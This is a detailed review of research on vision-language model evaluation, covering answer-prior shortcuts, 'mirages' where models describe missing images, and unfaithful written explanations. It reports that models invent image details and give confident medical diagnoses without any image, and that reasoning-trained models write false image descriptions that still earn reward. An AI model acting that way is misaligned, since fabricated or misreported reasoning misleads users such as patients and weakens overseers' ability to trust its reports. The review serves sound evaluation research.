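Teney and colleagues showed the effect with a simple method they devised, which penalises a model for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. With the setting that did best on the VQA-CP test, the model's score rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than every published method they listed. But its accuracy on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. In the customary check on VQA v2, the score fell by only 2.7 points.

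They recommended scoring the same trained model on both kinds of question, and concentrating on questions with answers other than yes/no or numbers, where guessing gains little. On those, a milder setting of their penalty raised the test score by 2.0 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.3, so the real improvement was small. Training models to focus on the image regions people look at had also raised VQA-CP scores, but *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) cites evidence that such gains persist when the regions are chosen at random.

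### Checking more than the answer

Hudson and Manning built GQA by generating 22 million questions from detailed descriptions of the objects in 113,018 photographs, including their properties and relations. Because a program wrote the questions, they could group them precisely by subject, such as the colour of apples. They then discarded some questions with common answers to make the answer frequencies in each group more even, which left 1.7 million questions. They deliberately kept the order of the frequencies, so the most common answer in each group stayed the most common. A model given only the questions scored 41.1%. MAC, the best model also given the images, scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%.

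GQA also has checks besides accuracy. The consistency check measures how well a model does on questions whose answers follow from those it has already answered correctly. For instance, if a red apple is to the left of the plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple. People scored 98.4%, MAC 81.6% and the blind model 68.7%. The grounding check measures how much of a model's attention, the weights that some models assign to regions of the image, falls on the regions the question concerns. MAC scored 82.2%.

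A model can also do well on two other checks, validity and plausibility, without seeing the image. An answer is valid if it is of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question, and plausible if it occurs with that object somewhere in the dataset. The blind model scored 96.4% on validity and 87.3% on plausibility, slightly higher than MAC on both.

Consistency and grounding are stricter tests, but a model can still pass them while relying on a prior. Suppose a model answers "red" for every apple. When the apple is red, it can also correctly answer "yes" to "Is the apple red?" and "no" to "Is it green?", and so pass the consistency check without using the apple's colour. It could even put all its attention on the apple, and so appear grounded, while still answering from the prior that apples are red.

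Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, tested for this by using the uneven frequencies that remained in GQA. For a group of questions with *d* possible answers, whose shares are p₁ to p_d, they calculated

evenness = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log *d*

Evenness is 1 when all the answers in a group of questions are equally common and 0 when only one ever occurs. A yes/no question type with 80% "yes" answers has an evenness of 0.72. The researchers kept only the groups with an evenness below 0.9 and compared accuracy on the common and rare answers within each. LXMERT, the strongest model they tested, scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. On the rarest answers, the models' accuracy was about 30 points below their overall scores.

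One model in the study received a correct list of the objects instead of the image, and it did almost as well on rare answers as on common ones. This suggests that the other models relied on the prior partly because they failed to recognise what was in the picture, which lends some support to Hudson and Manning's defence of guessing. The results also support the warning about VQA-CP, since three methods designed for that test lowered accuracy on GQA's rare answers from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

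### Shortcuts that need the image

A model can use the image and still take a shortcut, by combining a few words of the question with one object in the picture. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training data for such rules, using software that detects objects in the images. One rule is to answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. This is right for 98% of the 667 matching training questions, but it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the picture contains a racket and the field is for soccer.

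Testing the model without the image would not expose this rule. The model cannot apply the rule without the racket, so its score falls and it appears to pass the test, even though it uses only the presence of one object in the image.

About 90% of the 1.12 million rules that Dancette and colleagues found combine words with objects. A classifier made only of such rules scored 42.3% on VQA v2, close to the 44.1% of a neural network given no image. They collected the 63,298 questions, about 30% of the validation set, on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. UpDown, a standard model, scored 63.5% on the whole set and 33.9% on these counterexamples. VilBERT, which was first trained on many captioned images, scored 67.8% and 39.2%.

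The counterexamples also have less common answers and may be harder for other reasons, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the models use shortcuts. Their individual answers are better evidence. For some rules, both models gave the rule's answer every time it applied, including when it was wrong. One such rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four.

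Seven methods for reducing bias changed UpDown's score on the counterexamples by between −1.7 and +0.5 points, although six of them had raised its VQA-CP score by 4 to 19 points.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces nine test sets built from VQA v2, each for a different cue or combination of cues, such as the opening words, a keyword or an object. Each set contains questions whose answers are rare given that cue. A method called LMH, which does well on VQA-CP, beat the model it was built on in only a few of the nine. The training data keep their natural answer frequencies, so developers can't exploit an artificial inversion of them. Si and colleagues also want developers to choose settings using only ordinary questions, because in practice nobody knows in advance how the data will shift. Kervadec and colleagues, by contrast, had supplied a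 validation set with the shift built in.

Si and colleagues reason that if a model improves on more of these sets at once, it is more likely to have learned the intended solution. But the nine sets don't test every cue, and the object cues cover only 81 kinds of object.

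## What current models do when the image is removed or swapped

Early VQA researchers trained their blind models on questions and answers alone. A current VLM has also learned from images, so it could point out when the image is missing. But Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that VLMs often confidently describe an image they never received, which they call a mirage.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

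To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, on subjects from chest X-rays to licence plates and floor plans. They sent each question with no image and no further instructions. They used GPT-5 to classify each response by whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The average rate was above 60% across the models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

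The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each citing textbook structures.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, but they returned when the prompt falsely said that the message had one attachment. The researchers used the same statement when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but it named diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. This setup resembles a failed upload,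 where the software reports an attachment that never arrived, more than a patient forgetting to attach a picture.

Later estimates of how often models report that an image is missing vary. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) counts any confident answer without relevant visual evidence as a mirage, and reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions without the images, and only 9.2% of the responses explicitly acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing.

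By contrast, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, found no mirages when they replaced 183 medical images with a uniform grey picture. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all nine responded with requests for a better image. These models are newer than those in *Mirage*, but the test was also easier in one respect, because the instructions listed a request for a better image among the permitted responses. The test therefore doesn't show how the same models would respond to a question with no image and no such instructions.

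### How much of the score survives

A mirage would do less damage to benchmark scores if the answers that came with it were usually wrong. To find out how often they are right, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images (or video frames), and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 45 without them. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. The four models averaged between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. One of the six benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, consists of academic questions, and its designers had already removed those that text-only models could solve.

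The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that gets 80% with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 62.5%. On a five-option test, the same model would have a score of 25%. This also weakens one of the paper's main findings, that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes/no questions. A model that guessed at random without the images would be expected to fit that finding, because images can add at most 50 points to a score of 50%.

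Some of the paper's own numbers also don't fit the claim. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32.1%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. Adding the images raised its accuracy by 36.7 percentage points. These counts come from a later part of the paper and may reflect a separate run.

In other studies, the drop in score varied widely between sets of questions. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from diagnostic questions published by two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). GPT-5 lost 3.7 points on the *JAMA* questions and 13.3 on the *NEJM* ones. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with blank ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.6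 points. On *HumanVQA* (2026), a non-medical test, one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models lost 34.1 points.

| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 96% |
| Italian exam | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 93% |
| *NEJM* | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% |
| *HumanVQA* | GPT-6 Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% | 61% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | 28 models together | 35.5% | 21.0% | 59% |

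The differences come largely from the questions. Three clinicians rated each benchmark that Gu and colleagues used and judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text. *MMGist* (2026) gave five smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of some widely used benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. But it is possible to write questions that need their images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which six openly available models lost between 34 and 61 points on the basic versions of its questions.

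### A text-only model at the top of the ranking

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model could do from wording alone after training on a benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

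In his reply, *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus takes this top rank as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". He concludes that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. The result certainly damages ReXVQA. But the winning model was small, and Asadi and colleagues had trained it on the benchmark's wording, while the radiologists had no such practice. Its success shows that many of the answers can be worked out from the wording, but not that GPT-5 or Gemini gets its answers that way.

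Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks without the images. In one version, they used the usual prompt. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the usual prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in 5.

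They infer that the model works in two different ways, and that when it behaves as if it had an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That may be so, but one model and one change of wording are weak evidence, and the warning might just make the model more cautious. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess, and under either explanation this probably misses some.

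### The B-Clean filter

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. The experimenter first runs each model on the benchmark without images and without telling it that they are missing. The experimenter then discards every question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

The filter used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 456, 468 and 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images. It removed the 802 questions that at least one model answered correctly, leaving 240. It also removed about three quarters of the other two benchmarks. The last column below shows how much it would have removed if all three models had picked options at random.

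| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 before | GPT-5.1 after | Removed | Removed by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5 options) | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 57.8% |

With five options, a random guess is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guesses are all wrong on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the questions. The filter would discard the other 48.8% even if the wording contained no clues. The real models did better than random guessing, so some of the discarded questions must have contained clues. But many were discarded because of lucky guesses, and adding more models would shrink the benchmark further.

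The scores after filtering are harder to interpret, because the filter keeps only the questions that all three models got wrong without the image. The wording of many of these may point towards a wrong option. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, and the two Gemini models scored only 22.1% and 23.2%. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the models get almost nothing from microscope images. If one of the models ignored the images and always gave the same answer to the same question, it would score 0% on the filtered set. Compared with that baseline, the images helped GPT-5.1 get 37 of the 240 questions right. Questions with a mistake in the answer key would also tend to survive the filter, since a model that reasons well will get them wrong.

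The published counts allow a rough check on this. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly with images. The filter kept 37 of these, so about 604 were among the 802 questions it discarded. GPT-5.1 had answered 456 of the discarded questions correctly without images. Even if it got all 456 right again with images, it must also have got at least 148 of the other 346 right, or 43%. It had got those 346 wrong without images, and the filter discarded them only because one of the Gemini models had got them right. Guessing again at random on the 346 would have produced about 69 correct answers, so the images evidently helped, and the filter discarded much of the evidence that they did.

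Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures, and recommend using them only to rank the models that took part in the filtering. They report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. After filtering, these two models were only about two points apart on one benchmark (roughly ten questions) and one point on the other (roughly five). Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

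### What a correct answer without the image proves

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a doctor reads that a patient has had a fever and a productive cough for three days, and suspects pneumonia. The chest X-ray confirms it. The doctor would have given the same diagnosis without the X-ray, so the doctor's mirage score on this case is 100%. But the doctor did look at the X-ray, and would have changed the diagnosis if it had shown a collapsed lung.

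The inequality used earlier to compare two models also applies to one model tested with and without images. GPT-5's loss of 13.3 points on the *NEJM* questions therefore means that removing the images changed at least 13.3% of its answers, but it sets no useful upper limit. If a model scores 80 out of 100 without images and 85 with them, the images may have changed 5 answers, or they may have changed 25, correcting 15 and making 10 right answers wrong. An answer that stays the same may also still depend on the image, as the doctor's did.

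Asadi and colleagues accept this. They claim that current evaluations often can't show whether a model used the image, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images. They also say a model should ask for the missing image instead of answering, which is a fair criticism whatever the models do when the image is there.

A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. On the Italian exam questions, GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by 2.4 points. Felizzi and colleagues call GPT-4o's drop the strongest evidence of visual grounding among their four models, but they also report that it came largely from refusals to answer. Those refusals were appropriate and show that the model detected the blank picture, but they reveal little about how it would have used a real one.

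When a model can answer from the text alone, it is often through legitimate medical reasoning. One of the Italian questions describes a 73-year-old man with a history of melanoma who has a growing brown patch below the collarbone. The patch is 3 cm wide and rough, with clear margins, and he has several others like it. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without seeing the photograph. A clinician would also use this information, and a model that ignored it would be worse at diagnosis.

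Gu and colleagues addressed this objection by selecting 175 *NEJM* questions that the clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Many ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and list five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them, again because it usually refused to answer.

To find out where the extra 17.7 points came from, Gu and colleagues altered the options. Shuffling their order lowered GPT-5's score without images by ten questions, to 32.0%, and raised its score with images by eight questions. They attribute the rise partly to chance, which could also explain much of the drop. Replacing the wrong options with diagnoses from other questions had a clearer effect. GPT-5's score without images fell steadily as more of the four wrong options were replaced, reaching 20.0% when all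 four were new.

So without the images, GPT-5 was relying on the particular set of options. It may have memorised some of the questions, which are available online, or it may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers to go with a right one. With the images, the same replacements raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the images clearly affected its answers. A diagnosis from an unrelated question is easy to rule out once the picture is there.

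### Signs inside the model

If removing the image can't reveal what a model does when the image is present, the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) might. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined these activations in two openly available VLMs, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected responses to questions from three benchmarks with the image present and sorted them into two classes. A response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer or was uncertain.

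They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from the activations whether a response is mirage-like. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image, where one wording had led to a mirage-like response and the other had not. Linear probes on the models' main layer-by-layer activations were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses was right 45–67% of the time and did worse than the probes in every comparison.

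Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% in one case. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Ben-Levi and colleagues defined the two classes partly by whether the model had refused to answer without the image, and a refusal is probably easy to detect in the activations from that run.

They suggest that mirages have two causes. The model may sometimes answer directly from the text, and at other times form an internal representation of the missing image and answer from that. If so, removing clues from the wording of benchmark questions would prevent only the first kind. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions offer few clues. GPT-5 Mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like responses there were to questions a person could not answer without the image, compared with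 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. The objection about the doctor also applies to their labels. A model that examined the image properly and found what the text suggested would give the same answer both times, and this method would class its response as mirage-like.

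### Changing the image instead of removing it

An experimenter can tell whether a model follows the text or the image only when the two point to different answers. A blank image supports no answer, so it can't create this conflict, and researchers have begun to use other substitutes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares blank, scrambled and missing images with a real image that looks similar but has a different correct answer. Wrong images are also harder for models to detect than blank ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that eliminated mirages on blank images but left some on real images of the wrong thing.

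Gu and colleagues ran an early version of this test on 40 *NEJM* questions. They replaced each image with one that made a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to revise answers when the image changes.

The results support a more favourable reading, because swapping the image also changed the correct answer. If GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its original answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%, since every answer that was right before would now be wrong. It scored 51.7%, so the new image led it to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. It may have kept its old answer on many of the others, but the test doesn't establish how often. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement images, which they found by searching the web, may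 have been harder to interpret.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, added a control for such differences. They asked yes/no questions about findings on chest X-rays and made two swaps for each. One replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label for the finding. The other replaced it with another patient's that had the same label, which shouldn't change the answer. Among the answers a model first got right, they calculated

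share changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap

The result is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and close to zero for one that changes its answers at random. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so it scored zero. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its answers after the opposite-label swap and 13.6% after the same-label swap, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Gemma 4, a general model from Google, changed 53.6% and 22.3% in the same two tests, which is good evidence that it was using the X-rays.

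In the same experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B was in the doctor's situation. It changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, compared with 25.7% when the replacement had the same label. With no X-ray at all, it still gave 64.3% of the answers it had originally got right, so a removal test alone would make it look as though it hardly needed the images.

Even the models that used the X-rays kept about half of their correct answers when the image swap reversed the label. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that sees only the image, and it kept about 40% of its correct answers after the same swap. Some of the persistence must therefore come from misread X-rays or faulty labels rather than from reliance on the text.

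How much a model uses the image can also depend on the text in the prompt. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) gave the medical model MedGemma-27B questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the answers when the model had only the image and the question, but 4.3% when the prompt also contained the radiologist's written report on the original X-ray. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding a warning that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

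Relying on the report is sensible if the task is to summarise what the radiologist found, but it is a serious fault if the model is supposed to provide a second opinion on the image. The comparison is also of little use for measuring the report's influence on five of the findings. Without the report, the model answered "yes" to almost every question about them, so swapping could change little.

A swapped X-ray differs from the original in many ways besides the finding. Gurram and colleagues erased only the lesion, using software to fill the area with artificial tissue. In control images, they left the lesion alone and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere. Their score is the share of images with the lesion erased on which a model failed to report the finding, minus the same share for control images. A model that ignores the image scores 0, and so does one that reacts to any sign of editing.

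The nine commercial models that had never reported a finding on a blank image scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right 83–89% of the time on images that still showed the lesion, but they also reported the finding on 41–62% of the 219 images from which the software had erased it. So the lesion influenced their answers, but they often gave the same answer when it was gone.

Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because almost half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and another abnormality might have remained in the picture. The erasures were also imperfect. When Gurram and colleagues showed 36 of the edited images to a radiologist or a gastroenterologist, depending on the type of image, the specialist still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models together reported it 43% of the time. That figure has a wide margin of error, from 32% to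 56%, and so far rests on one specialist's opinion per image. Even the lower end is slightly above 31%, the highest rate at which any of the nine models reported a finding on unedited images without lesions.

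## Written explanations that do not match the image

Along with an answer, most current VLMs write several sentences about what the image shows. These sentences look like a record of how the model reached the answer, but the model produces them in the same way as any other text. Software turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, and the model takes these in together with the words of the question. It then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation to get the next. For an image *v*, a question *q* and a text of *T* tokens w₁ to w_T, the probability of the whole text is

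P(text | *v*, *q*) = Πₜ P(wₜ | *v*, *q*, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each token can depend on the image but doesn't have to. A model may generate "The top lamp is lit" because the photograph shows a lit lamp, or because similar phrases often come before the word "red" in its training text.

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Many models therefore write their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer can then depend on the reasoning, because the model uses earlier tokens as input when it generates later ones. But the input also still includes the image and the question. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to the answer, one through the written chain and one that bypasses it, in which case the chain justifies an answer that did not depend on it.

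Training often does little to close this second route. Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zhao, Shah and colleagues used a typical scoring rule in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026). A response earned 0.1 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, and 1 if the answer was also correct.

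Suppose a model trained this way sees the photograph of the junction with the red light. One response describes the lit lamp. Another describes a police officer with a raised hand, although there is no officer in the picture. Both conclude "red" and earn a reward of 1, so the training reinforces the description of the invented officer as much as the description of the real lamp. A false statement lowers the reward only when it leads to a wrong answer, so the training does not discourage false statements that leave the answer correct.

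### Three faults in an explanation

An explanation of a correct answer can describe the image inaccurately, describe it accurately but have had no influence on the answer, or leave out a cue that the answer depended on.

| Fault | Example, when the model correctly answers "red" | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False description | "A police officer is holding up a hand", when there is no officer | Compare the text with the image |
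| True description that played no part | "The top lamp is lit", when the model would have answered "red" whatever the lamp showed | Change the lamp, or the sentence about it, and see whether the answer changes |
| Unmentioned cue | Nothing about the brake lights, which the model relied on | Add or remove the cue and see whether the answer changes |

An explanation can have several of these faults at once. For example, if a model relies on the brake lights but its explanation mentions only the lamp, the explanation omits the cue the model used and includes one it did not use. If the model relied on both, the same explanation still omits a cue, but the lamp did contribute to the prediction.

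A written explanation can misdescribe the image and still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The model could produce the same text about a police officer in two different ways. If it mistook a signpost for an officer and answered on that basis, the explanation is an accurate account of a bad internal rationale. If it based its answer on the lit lamp but wrote about an officer anyway, the internal rationale was sound and the explanation misreports it.

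### Correct diagnoses with flawed descriptions

Researchers began by counting false image descriptions, which anyone who can interpret the image can check without access to the model. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed count in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then graded each part of the model's text with the journal's answer and explanation available.

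GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the physicians could look things up, they reached 95.2%. Of the model's 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the written explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

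In one of these cases, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right option but gave no sound reason for ruling out a condition with the same eye sign but a very different cause, which is a gap in the argument rather than a false statement.

The 35.5% is a rough figure because it is based on one physician's grade per case. Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade 34 of the cases and measured how well the grades agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.70 on the reasoning, 0.56 on the medical knowledge and 0.47 on the image descriptions, where the graders found the most flaws.

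The true rate might be higher. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to report more flaws, which suggests that the others missed some. Nobody graded the physicians' own reasons, so there is no human baseline. Some physicians may have picked the right option after misreading the picture.

In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result with the same model. They showed health professionals two explanations for each of 150 medical exam questions, one by GPT-4V and one by an expert. The health professionals did not know who had written each explanation, or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. On the 95 questions GPT-4V got right, they preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. On the 55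 it got wrong, they preferred the expert's 47 times and never GPT-4V's.

These results are compatible with Jin's. The raters chose between two texts, which they could do without checking every statement against the picture. Yang and colleagues looked for misread images only among the wrong answers, and found them in 42 of 55. Of the 95 explanations for correct answers, 15 lacked an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the answer.

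### False descriptions in reasoning models

GPT-4V wrote its explanations because the prompt asked for them, whereas later reasoning models write a chain of thought by default. Uppaal and colleagues tested four small reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to split each chain into sentences, pick out those that described the image, and check them against it. They use "unfaithful" to mean only that a description doesn't match the image.

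On three tests of perception, between 8.4% and 22.0% of the descriptions by one model, ThinkLite-VL, were false. The share was lowest on the test where the model was least accurate (35.0%). On that test, the model with the highest share of false descriptions (11.8%) was the most accurate of the four (50.7%), and the model with the lowest share (6.9%) was the least accurate (30.7%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but benchmark scores were clearly a poor guide to how truthfully these models described the images.

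These rates depend on the judgement of Claude 4 Sonnet. Its counts of descriptive sentences had a correlation of 0.93 with those of two human annotators, but the correlation was only 0.69 for counts of false ones. The rates cover all chains, including those that ended in a wrong answer.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, make it possible to separate the two. They gave five models 209 visual puzzles and told each model to describe the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, then solve it. GPT-5.2 compared each description with one that people had verified, and failed it if it omitted, misidentified or invented something relevant. The published percentages imply these counts:

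| Model | Correct answers when the description passed | Correct answers when the description failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

When GPT-4o's description failed, its answer was nearly always wrong too. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, were about as likely to answer correctly whether or not their descriptions failed. About 14% and 15% of their correct answers, respectively, came with a failed description.

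Some of these descriptions were probably adequate, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn. Human labels differed from GPT-5.2's on about 13 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But even if GPT-5.2 had wrongly failed all of those, 14 of Claude Opus 5's correct answers and 11 of GPT-5.6 Sol's would still have come with a faulty description. The newer models may have detected details that they left out of the description, or worked on the puzzle internally before writing anything.

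### Whether the answer depends on the text

If a model can solve a puzzle after describing it badly, the text may have no effect on its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the text. Zhao and colleagues took five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, and asked them about the positions of objects in pictures. In one condition they replaced the reasoning with a filler sentence, so that the model had to answer at once. Accuracy changed by less than two points in 21 of 25 comparisons, and the largest change was an improvement of about six points. So these models usually did not need to write out their reasoning to get the answer, although they were less certain without it, spreading their probability over more options.

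By contrast, accuracy fell substantially when Zhao and colleagues either put a misleading caption in the prompt or started the model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture. A false chain of thought can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't need a chain of thought to get the right one. Adding "But I think" after the false start recovered part of the lost accuracy.

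They also used a language model to check whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the final answer. When the reasoning began with false text, many correct answers followed reasoning that had reached a different conclusion. The models most resistant to the false text were also the most inconsistent, even on ordinary questions. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the scoring rule described above, its accuracy rose but its consistency fell. Adding a reward for consistency corrected this, but combining that reward with misleading training examples sometimes led the model to use shortcuts.

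Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate and more consistent under the same pressure. The comparison is not quite fair. Outsiders can't insert text into these models' reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues could only tell them in the prompt to begin from the false statement.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) measured the effect of inserting one false sentence into a model's reasoning. They tested ten open reasoning models on 3,000 questions about charts, photographs of natural scenes, and mathematics problems shown as images. They began the model's reasoning with a plausible but false statement, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue", and let the model continue. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both with no inserted statement and with a true one in the same place.

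The models still got 94% of the natural-scene questions right with a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. With the false sentence, they got 50% right and gave the answer it implied in 46% of cases. They did better with false sentences on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%), where a false number is more likely to clash with something else on the page. Results also varied widely between models. On natural scenes with the false sentence, Gemma-4-26B got 84% right and ERNIE-4.5-VL got 16%.

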